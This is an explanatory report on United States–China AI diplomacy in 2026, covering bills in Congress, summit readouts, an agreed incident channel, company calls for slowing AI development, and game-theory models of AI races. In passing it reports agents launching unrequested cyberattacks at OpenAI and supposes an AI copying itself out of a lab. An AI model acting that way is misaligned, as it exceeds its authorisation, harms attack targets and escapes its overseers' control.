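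A resolution of this kind expresses an opinion, and supporting it doesn't rule out diplomacy. Coons and another backer, Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, were among the ten Senate Foreign Relations Democrats who said after the Beijing summit that it was important to maintain dialogue with China, but criticized Trump for achieving too little there. An incident channel would fit easily with the resolution, but a mutual pause would be harder to reconcile with it because the resolution aims to ensure that American companies build the next generation of models first.

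The parties have made the most joint progress on export controls. Cotton introduced a bill that would require advanced chips to carry location tracking and exporters to notify the government if chips went astray or someone tampered with them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 0 in March 2026. Trade groups for the AI and chip industries lobbied against Cotton's version, arguing that it would make foreign customers distrust American products.

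A second bill, from Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Schumer and Kim, covers chipmaking machines. It would direct the Commerce and State departments to work with allied countries to stop those countries' companies from supplying Chinese chipmakers. If an ally refused, the United States would apply its own controls to that ally's companies. The Dutch government objected on behalf of ASML, which makes some of the machines. Roll Call reported that by September, Senate Republicans had agreed to add both bills to the annual defense bill, which was delayed until after the elections.

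The Ricketts bill is in a sense a proposal for international AI rules, since it would have several governments enforce the same restriction against China. The Van Hollen letter, however, depends on China's cooperation. Losing access to chipmaking equipment might make China less willing to cooperate, or more willing if it thinks a deal could restore access.

Senators from both parties have also proposed international cooperation on AI standards. Republicans Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn and Democrats Cantwell and Hickenlooper introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in February 2026. Section 111 would have the government seek coalitions with "like-minded governments" to develop technical standards, collaborate on research, identify good practices for securing AI models and counter the influence of foreign adversaries. Private companies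 would lead standards development. The section would not limit how powerful a system anyone could build.

China would be ineligible to join until the U.S. Trade Representative reported that it was keeping the promises it made when it joined the World Trade Organization. Officials would then have to send Congress a report explaining why cooperation served American security, what technology China might gain, how they would handle human rights concerns, and how well they could monitor China's commitments. The Trade Representative has criticized China's record for years, so the first condition alone could keep China out for a long time.

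These conditions apply only to the coalitions in the bill, so the president could still make a separate agreement with Beijing. Cantwell apparently saw no contradiction between the bill, which she sponsored in February, and the Van Hollen letter, which she signed in September. Her two positions suggest that the United States could first agree on technical standards with allies and then negotiate separately with China. Young and Blackburn also sponsored the bill, but they have endorsed only the first of those steps.

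Other bipartisan efforts focus on domestic policy. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. In December, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas were setting up a House caucus on AI safety and innovation, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Whitesides said that Washington too often presented the choice as doing nothing or banning AI altogether. He and Beyer had both signed the September letter asking for dialogue with China. No Republican signed that letter, but the first to join a similar one could plausibly come from this caucus.

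### Alliances outside Congress

Republicans and Democrats have agreed on superintelligence more easily when they are out of office. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The signers included Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist; Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser; and the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

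The statement did not specify whether the prohibition should come through national laws, a treaty or both. That vagueness probably helped it attract such different people, since someone could sign it while wanting a mutual ban with inspections, an American ban backed by export controls, or only a warning to the companies. The signatures are good evidence that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines, but they do little to show that the signers agree on what to ask of China.

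Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican strategist who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, urged Trump to use the September summit to secure "a strong international agreement" with Xi that would be enforceable and verifiable. He made the appeal in *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, an opinion article in the conservative Washington Examiner. The article opened with Trump's reputation as a dealmaker, which is consistent with some polls suggesting that Republicans would be more receptive to an agreement if Trump negotiated it. Three weeks after the article appeared, Steinhauser praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but declined to endorse their ban, saying that a "more measured approach" was necessary.

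### Where members of each party stand

In the table, "narrow safety measures" means steps such as warnings and common standards, which would leave each country free to build what it likes. The table covers only the members of Congress discussed above and counts Sanders with the Democrats.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dialogue with China on AI | Van Hollen and 16 other senators; Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and 26 other representatives; Sanders; Kim, depending on the details | Lankford; Banks, on a narrow range of subjects |
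| Narrow safety measures with China | Meeks, Bera, Jacobs and their cosigners (crisis channel, shared standards); Khanna (standards, with inspections) | Banks, if the measure would serve the United States even when China cheated |
| Technical standards with friendly countries | Cantwell, Hickenlooper | Young, Blackburn |
| Limits on development that would also apply to China | Sanders and Casar (ban on superintelligence); Van Hollen and 16 other senators (asked Trump to consider a mutual pause) | None of those discussed; Lankford favors an agreement but has not said what it should contain |
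| Doubts or opposition | Blumenthal (wary of a dialogue) | Banks (against arms control agreements on AI) |

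## What has the United States agreed to and refused so far?

The United States has agreed to hold talks with China about AI and to set up an incident channel. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi have also agreed that people should be involved in major military decisions. Neither the Biden nor the Trump administration has accepted a binding limit on how powerful an AI system American companies may build. Biden's officials were willing to sign joint statements with dozens of countries, while Trump's have refused to join some prominent ones and preferred to deal with China directly.

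### The record before 2026

In November 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They recognized that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together to understand the risks. The declaration was a political commitment that set no limits on development and created no way to check what anyone was doing.

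Later that month, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments should talk about AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two governments issued no joint statement and announced no second round of talks before Biden left office.

Biden and Xi did agree, when they met in Peru in November 2024, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement wasn't binding, and neither side gave up much by making it, because neither country was known to be planning to give that decision to a machine. Still, both governments reported the agreement in their own accounts of the meeting, and their public statements have not always matched since.

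Biden's administration also signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organization with 46 member countries. Biden left office without ratifying the convention, so its terms did not bind the United States. The convention mainly covers issues such as discrimination and privacy, exempts activities that protect national security, and would not have capped the training of frontier models even if ratified.

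The Trump administration changed direction within weeks of taking office. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. Vice President JD Vance warned the other governments against excessive regulation. Like the Bletchley declaration, the Paris statement was not binding, so the administration was refusing an approach to AI more than any particular obligation.

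Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies. That same week, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons. So the administration was willing to work with other countries on some AI projects, at least if it led them.

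### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing on May 14–15, 2026, but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The main AI result was the administration's plan for further talks about keeping AI models away from terrorists and criminals.

The two governments' published accounts concentrated on other subjects. Both gave priority to formal channels for managing trade, according to The Asia Group's *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit*, but they differed on the details of commercial deals, on geopolitics and on what should happen next with China's controls on rare earth exports. (A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. Each side writes one, and neither needs the other's approval.)

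The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) says the leaders agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability," a phrase both sides used. The Asia Group traced the wording to Xi and took its use in an American document as a sign that Washington was adopting Beijing's terms.

The United States and China used the same words but meant different things by them. Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the readouts and found that the White House was promoting a set of practical deals, while Beijing was promoting a doctrine about how the two powers should treat each other. Liu called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity." Such ambiguity can keep two governments talking, but it would be a poor basis for a rule about AI training, because each side would need to know exactly what the other had promised.

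On July 21, Reuters first reported plans for an official AI dialogue. According to Asia Times, the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property were expected to lead the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington. Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington was interested because it feared falling behind, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. State media had an obvious motive for saying so, and the administration's security concerns would explain the interest just as well.

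### Washington, September 2026

The September results came mostly from trade negotiators. American and Chinese officials discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, held the weekend before Xi arrived. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive, which is how Chinese state media usually describe talks that went fairly well. China's commerce ministry later called them the two countries' first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two governments had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in 2024.

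Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent spent the weekend pressing for an American proposal to create an alert system for AI incidents that amounted to national security threats.

Trump sounded much less interested. On September 24, the day of his meeting with Xi, he wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and that China felt the same way. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) carried the statement from Bloomberg, which reported that he expected no moves toward guardrails at the summit. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) noted the contrast with what Trump's own officials were doing.

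Trump's description of China's position is hard to reconcile with Xi's call at the White House for safeguards that would keep AI under human control, as reported in The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump may have meant only that Beijing did not want binding limits either. That could well be true, since a government can call for general safeguards and still resist any specific restriction on its own companies.

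The White House published its results late on September 25 in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published a list of eight the next day in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), with AI seventh. The table compares the Chinese list with the American wording in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

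| Point | American text | Chinese text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The countries "established" it | The countries agree on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
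| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one for SI incidents | Agreed to establish one for AI incidents |
| What to call the technology | The leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Uses "AI" and lists no agreement on a name |

The two texts match on everything important. Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel, which makes these the best-documented AI results of the year. The change of name was the only result that just one side reported. The Chinese government still uses "AI", so Xi probably agreed to no more than letting Trump use his own term.

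The name could mislead American readers, though. Both governments described the talks as being about AI in general, and neither has promised to discuss superintelligence in the stricter sense.

They have not promised much else, either. An exchange of views does not require either side to change anything, and an incident channel requires a government to report incidents only in circumstances that the two sides have yet to define. Under U.S. law, the results count as a dialogue and a political commitment, so Trump did not need a vote in Congress. The outcome came close to what 29 House Democrats had asked for a week earlier but fell well short of the formal agreement that 17 Democratic senators wanted.

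CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued its working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible." This could matter for AI because if one country's automated system behaved strangely near the other's forces, officers might need to reach each other faster than trade negotiators could.

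Two days after the Chinese list appeared, China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Beijing thus presented the talks as a way to develop AI as well as control it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent discussed sharing practices for testing AI systems. Sharing tests goes further than sharing warnings, because it can show each side what the other considers dangerous before anything goes wrong. But governments can compare tests without promising to stop a model that fails one.

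Trump and Xi met again on November 19 in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had reached an understanding about military AI, which he ranked among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes."

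He also put it two other ways, saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved." The first version covers any military decision, while these two cover only major ones. The difference matters for weapons such as the guns on some warships that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would be too slow. A rule about every decision might forbid these guns, but a rule about major operations would not.

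The word "involved" is just as loose. It covers both a commander who approves each target and one who approves an operation and then lets software choose a thousand targets. Since 2012, a Defense Department directive has called for weapons that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which is similarly vague. If the understanding requires no more than the directive, the United States has promised China little that it was not already supposed to do.

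China's account of the meeting contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control." Xinhua reported one joint decision, to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and did not connect that plan with AI.

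Bessent's account may still be accurate. Readouts leave things out, and Xi's remarks about human control are consistent with what Bessent described. The two leaders may have agreed in conversation that machines should not start wars. Bessent may then have called this an agreement, while Chinese officials thought it too informal to list. But if only one side has described a promise, the other can easily deny it or read it narrowly. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covered far less, but both governments published it, so each could cite the other's published wording.

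Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work in practice. Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" without naming any, according to AsiaOne. Without a definition of a major operation, or a way for one military to learn how the other's software makes decisions, neither country could tell whether the other was keeping its word.

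The two presidents also met Russian President Vladimir Putin that day, and the three released a joint text that doesn't mention AI, even in nuclear decisions (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). Its four points cover UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and nuclear weapons. The last repeats that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks. The omission of AI doesn't show that Washington or Beijing has abandoned the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, because Russia had no part in that statement.

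### Did they agree on "minimum guardrails"?

The United States and China have probably not agreed to "minimum guardrails" for AI in any sense that would bind either country. The claim that they agreed comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), which reported on the day of the Shenzhen meeting that the leaders had agreed to establish them to manage AI safety. The phrase does not appear in Xinhua's readout or in the declaration with Russia.

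Trump made a similar statement after the meeting, saying that he and Xi had agreed that having guardrails for AI was good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Agreeing that guardrails are good does not commit either country to establishing them or specify what they would be. BigGo Finance also reported that the leaders had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition.

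The same report also looks too confident in saying that the leaders had agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January. Reuters reporting in AsiaOne indicated that the truce's future would be left to the next Trump–Xi meeting, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on tariffs, rare earths or advanced technology from the three-way summit. The phrase "minimum guardrails" is most likely a stronger version of Trump's remark.

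Still, Trump's tone had changed. In September, he wanted to leave AI where it was, and by November he was telling reporters that guardrails were a good thing. Supporters of an agreement can take some encouragement from that, although he had not named a guardrail he would accept for American companies.

### Has the dialogue met, and does the channel work?

The two governments held one session on AI before the Washington summit, during the September trade talks. Both promised another exchange for November. As of early December, there is no public confirmation that it took place.

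Trump and Xi talked about AI in Shenzhen, and either government could decide to count that as the promised exchange. But neither Xinhua nor Bessent, in the remarks AsiaOne reported, described it as a session of the dialogue. A conversation between presidents also could not replace a meeting of officials, who would have time to go through what each side tests for and which failures worry it most. Officials may have met privately, but if so, nobody outside the two governments knows what they discussed.

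It is also unclear who will run later sessions. Diplomats and national security officials held the 2024 Geneva talks, whereas the September session was part of trade talks led on the American side by the Treasury secretary. Those talks are frequent and both presidents follow them, so the AI dialogue may get more done there than it would on its own. But a tariff dispute could interrupt it, or one side could give up a safety measure in exchange for a commercial concession.

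There is even less evidence that the incident channel works. The governments agreed in September to establish it, and neither has since announced that it has opened. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Stan reported that the White House did not define an incident in its fact sheet.

The American proposal would have limited alerts to national security threats. That would cover an AI system attacking a power grid, but it might not cover one that had copied itself out of a laboratory and so far done no damage. People worried about loss of control would most want early warning of that kind of event. The two governments have promised to create the channel, but it won't exist until they settle questions like this.

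### Why oppose global rules but deal with China?

In September, just after the summit, Kratsios wrote in a post that the United States was committed to diplomacy on AI, but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control." Stan, who quoted the post, added that Washington had asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

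That position is consistent. An international body with authority over AI could make decisions the United States had voted against, and might give inspectors or officials from other countries some say over American companies. A dialogue with China gives no outsider any authority. Trump can choose what to discuss, refuse any proposal and end the talks whenever he likes.

China and the United States build the most capable models, so they could deal with many of the dangers without waiting for nearly 200 governments to agree. The administration might also expect to be outvoted in a large forum, particularly now that China has AI partnerships with dozens of countries, mostly in the Global South. A two-country agreement has the weakness of leaving out all other countries, including those where a company could move to avoid the rules.

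Trump seems to have two separate objections, one to international bodies making AI rules and one to rules that would slow American companies. A pause that applied only to American and Chinese companies would involve no global body, but his wish to leave AI "exactly where it is" still rules it out. Bilateral talks can avoid only the first objection.

Bessent's comments after Shenzhen fit this reading. He said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and, in the same interview, that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. So far the administration has accepted only arrangements it can describe as placing no burden on American companies. The administration also tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump met Xi, so it evidently saw no need to ease the competition to hold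 talks.

This is close to what the more cautious members of both parties in Congress have said they could support. House Democrats asked for a crisis channel, and keeping people in charge of American weapons may well serve American security even if China cheated, which is Senator Jim Banks's test. The Shenzhen summit as a whole may not have the same support. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, called the meeting with Xi and Putin "a historic embarrassment," Reuters reported. He was not talking about AI, but Democrats who distrust Trump's dealings with Xi may be slow to endorse an AI agreement that comes out of them.

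### What is due in Miami

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 leaders' summit in Miami. Trade will take up much of their time because they still have to complete tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and decide what happens to a trade arrangement that expires on January 10, 2027. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that disputes over AI chips and export controls also remained unresolved after their Shenzhen meeting.

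The two leaders could make real progress on AI without negotiating anything new. They could announce that the incident channel has opened and name the offices that will answer it, or publish the military understanding in words that both governments use. A wider G20 agreement looks less likely, because the United States, which is hosting, has asked the group to stay out of governing AI.

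## Should the United States negotiate at all?

The United States already talks to China about AI, and people in both parties support sharing warnings about accidents. It is harder to decide whether to negotiate limits on what companies and governments may build. Supporters of limits argue that AI's dangers are shared and that nobody can safely slow down alone. Opponents expect China to cheat and fear that American companies would lose their lead. The decision depends mostly on how dangerous an AI race would be and whether both governments believe it would be dangerous.

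### Dangers that cross borders

The simplest reason to negotiate is that American rules have little effect on AI systems built and run abroad. Senator Bernie Sanders made this case at his April event with American and Chinese scientists, warning that continued competition could lead humanity to "lose control" of AI, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told the same audience that AI companies could develop superintelligence within five years.

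*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents launched cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. No one was hurt. But Dario Amodei, who runs OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, worried that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over much of the internet, and such a swarm would cross national borders.

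One objection came from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wrote before Sanders's event that the real threat to AI safety was letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard. That is a reason to oppose other countries writing the rules, but it doesn't explain how American rules would apply to a laboratory in China. A better objection is that a shared danger may not produce much cooperation. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together."

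### The companies ask for a slowdown

The second argument for negotiating is that no company or country can slow down alone without falling behind. In 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies began making this argument too. When workers at those companies called for a slowdown in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders said they supported pacing AI's advance, according to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*.

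Amodei's essay of September 12 went further. He gave two reasons for slowing down. One was the OpenAI incident, and the other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He proposed three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult
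- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible," while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance

Altman had told his staff days earlier that OpenAI was open to slowing down, possibly with other companies, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On September 13, he wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness." He added that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, as ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reported. But he thought the companies needed the U.S. government's help with international coordination, according to a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support.

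AI Impacts, a research group's blog, asked the four men by name why they don't slow down if they all want to, and doubted that they would fail if they got together and decided to pause. The question is fair, but antitrust law is a real obstacle, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking it. China is another, and the four cannot negotiate with it for the U.S. government.

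A company can slow down a little by itself. In late November, Anthropic revealed a delay in training its next model, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the delay is at least six weeks and that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. But Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. An agreement would have to provide roughly the rest of that time.

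### What critics said about motives

Vice President JD Vance said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many AI companies were begging the government to regulate them, and compared it to a Trojan horse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public. Karpf was especially doubtful about outside evaluators without government power behind them. Karpf wrote that bank supervisors work because the law requires them, whereas evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill would be more like the accountants who failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

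Chinese critics saw a different motive in Amodei's essay. He had asked Washington to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Some American critics agreed. Shultz (2026) accused Amodei of agitating for an AI cold war in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

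A leading company gains if everyone slows down and keeps their current places. That explains Anthropic's support better than Altman's or Musk's, since by Karpf's account Anthropic was beating OpenAI. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it would profit. Motives matter more for the details, such as who chooses the evaluators and whether small companies must meet the same requirements as large ones, which is a reason for governments to write the rules themselves.

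### A race in numbers

A simple game shows why slowing down alone is hard. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to show restraint, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are made-up numbers, with the American payoff listed first, and higher is better.

| | China restrains | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

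The United States does better by racing than by showing restraint, whatever China does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if China shows restraint, and 1 rather than 0 if China races.

Let *p* be the probability, in American eyes, that China will restrain:

- restraining is worth 3*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 3*p*
- racing is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Whatever China does, the United States' payoff is exactly 1 higher if it races than if it doesn't, so trusting China more doesn't change its best choice. China faces the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both race and get 1 each, though both would prefer the 3 they would each get if neither raced.

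Now suppose that racing is dangerous even for a country that does it alone, because it may lose control of what it builds. The lone racer's payoff drops from 4 to 2, and nothing else changes. Restraining is still worth 3*p*, but racing is now worth 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + *p*. Restraint is better when

3*p* > 1 + *p*, so 2*p* > 1, so *p* > ½.

Each country should therefore choose restraint if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. At 60%, restraint is worth 1.8 and racing 1.6. At 40%, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing 1.4. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are now both stable, since neither country would want to switch alone. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Diplomats could accomplish more in this game than in the first because each country's best choice now depends on whether it trusts the other.

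An agreement could also turn the first game into the second. If other governments could reliably impose penalties worth 2 points on a lone racer, its payoff would fall from 4 to 2 even if AI posed no danger.

The example leaves out a lot. Real countries choose repeatedly, can watch each other and can retaliate, so restraint may survive even in the first game. They can also race a little or a lot, and their companies may not do what the governments want. Shared danger would probably also lower the payoff when both countries race. If that payoff fell from 1 to ½, restraint would be better above a probability of one third.

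The most important omission is that the two governments may disagree about the danger. If Washington believes it is in the second game but Beijing believes it is in the first, Beijing will race whatever it expects Washington to do, and Washington, knowing this, will race too. An agreement therefore requires both governments to fear AI, so scientific exchanges that persuade them of the same risk may help as much as the negotiations themselves.

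### What more detailed models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this problem. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each can improve its chances of winning by taking fewer precautions. The team with the highest skill minus caution wins, and its caution level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

When no team knows anyone's skill, the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if that is negative. *n* is the number of teams, μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners, and *e* is enmity, which equals 1 when a team considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. If μ and enmity are both 1, two teams run a 50% risk and five teams an 80% risk. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces their risk to zero. The exact figures mean little outside the model, but they suggest that diplomacy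 could reduce the danger by making each side less afraid of the other's success, even without limits on AI.

Transparency can increase the risk. If the same two hostile teams know each other's skill, the risk rises from 50% to about 67%, because the leading team cuts corners to stay ahead when it sees a competitor close behind.

A newer model, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), supports the opposite conclusion. Two companies choose continuously how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once AI gets ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, the companies race. At intermediate risk, both racing and slowing down are stable, as in the trust dilemma. When the risk is high, only slowing down is stable. Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain because a company can build a larger lead before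 its competitor notices and responds.

The two models differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose their level of caution once, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can keep reacting to each other. An agreement with regular checks and a response to violations is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. They modeled companies that care only about profit, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

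*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. It starts from what people who want to race believe, chiefly that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, a rival might attack before the project is finished, losing control of the system would be catastrophic, and even a controlled system could let a few people overpower the U.S. government. In the paper's example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a country that races alone gets 2 and one that holds back alone gets 0 (reading the payoffs in the order that fits the text). With these numbers, holding back is better if the probability *p* that the other country also holds back is above one in nine (10*p* > 1 + *p*).

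Others still see a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses alone becomes less secure. But the formula leaves out disasters that harm both countries. The paper justifies this omission on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a future one. A government that considered the two equally urgent would need a different formula.

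Whether an agreement on safety is worthwhile depends partly on how large the danger is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game in which two players who always choose safety can expect 59 points each. Two who never choose safety can expect 68 points each, multiplied by the chance that their accumulated risk does not wipe out their winnings. Choosing safety therefore gives both players a higher expected score once that risk exceeds 9/68, or about 13%, although unsafe choices remain tempting in every round.

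*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes a 15% risk of catastrophe from racing and none from pausing. It finds that a mutual pause can serve both countries' interests if the harm from a catastrophe would be large enough relative to the benefits of winning. Two of the seven researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the researchers acknowledge that the conditions for a pause currently look limited.

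### Negotiating early, and rules at home

Some supporters want a deal soon because the United States has more to bargain with while it leads. In *Republicans Need To Get A Superior AI Strategy — Fast*, published by the Daily Caller News Foundation, AI researcher Patrick Dugan urged Trump to negotiate a "binding grand bargain" with China in 2026, using the trade conflict as leverage. Under his proposal, the best AI systems would stay classified and below superintelligence, and each country would threaten war if the other broke the deal.

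The model by Roussel and colleagues offers some support for acting early. Two countries are most tempted to cut corners when they are nearly level, so if the American lead is shrinking, restraint may be harder to arrange later. But in some cases in the model, the leader would rather pause while the country behind keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake. China has little reason to accept a freeze that leaves it permanently second, and it could wait for a better bargaining position. An early deal would probably have to give China something in return.

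An agreement might also make American rules easier to pass. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China" (quoted in Roussel et al.). Even Bauschard, a critic of the idea of an AI race, agrees in *The Race to What?* (2026) that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Legislators who hold that view could vote for strict limits if China had accepted them too.

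Negotiating before regulating at home may be the wrong order. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a plan in which international coordination comes before serious domestic regulation. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the group later suggested that starting with domestic rules and expanding from there may be better. Domestic rules need no foreign consent, and making them wait for a treaty would let China, or anyone else who can stall the talks, block them.

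### Would a deal cost the United States its lead?

Trump's objection is that "Whoever wins AI wins." Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that a slowdown threatens both ways to win: reaching superintelligence first and making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. People had downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months, and a requirement that models be recallable would rule out American open-weight competitors.

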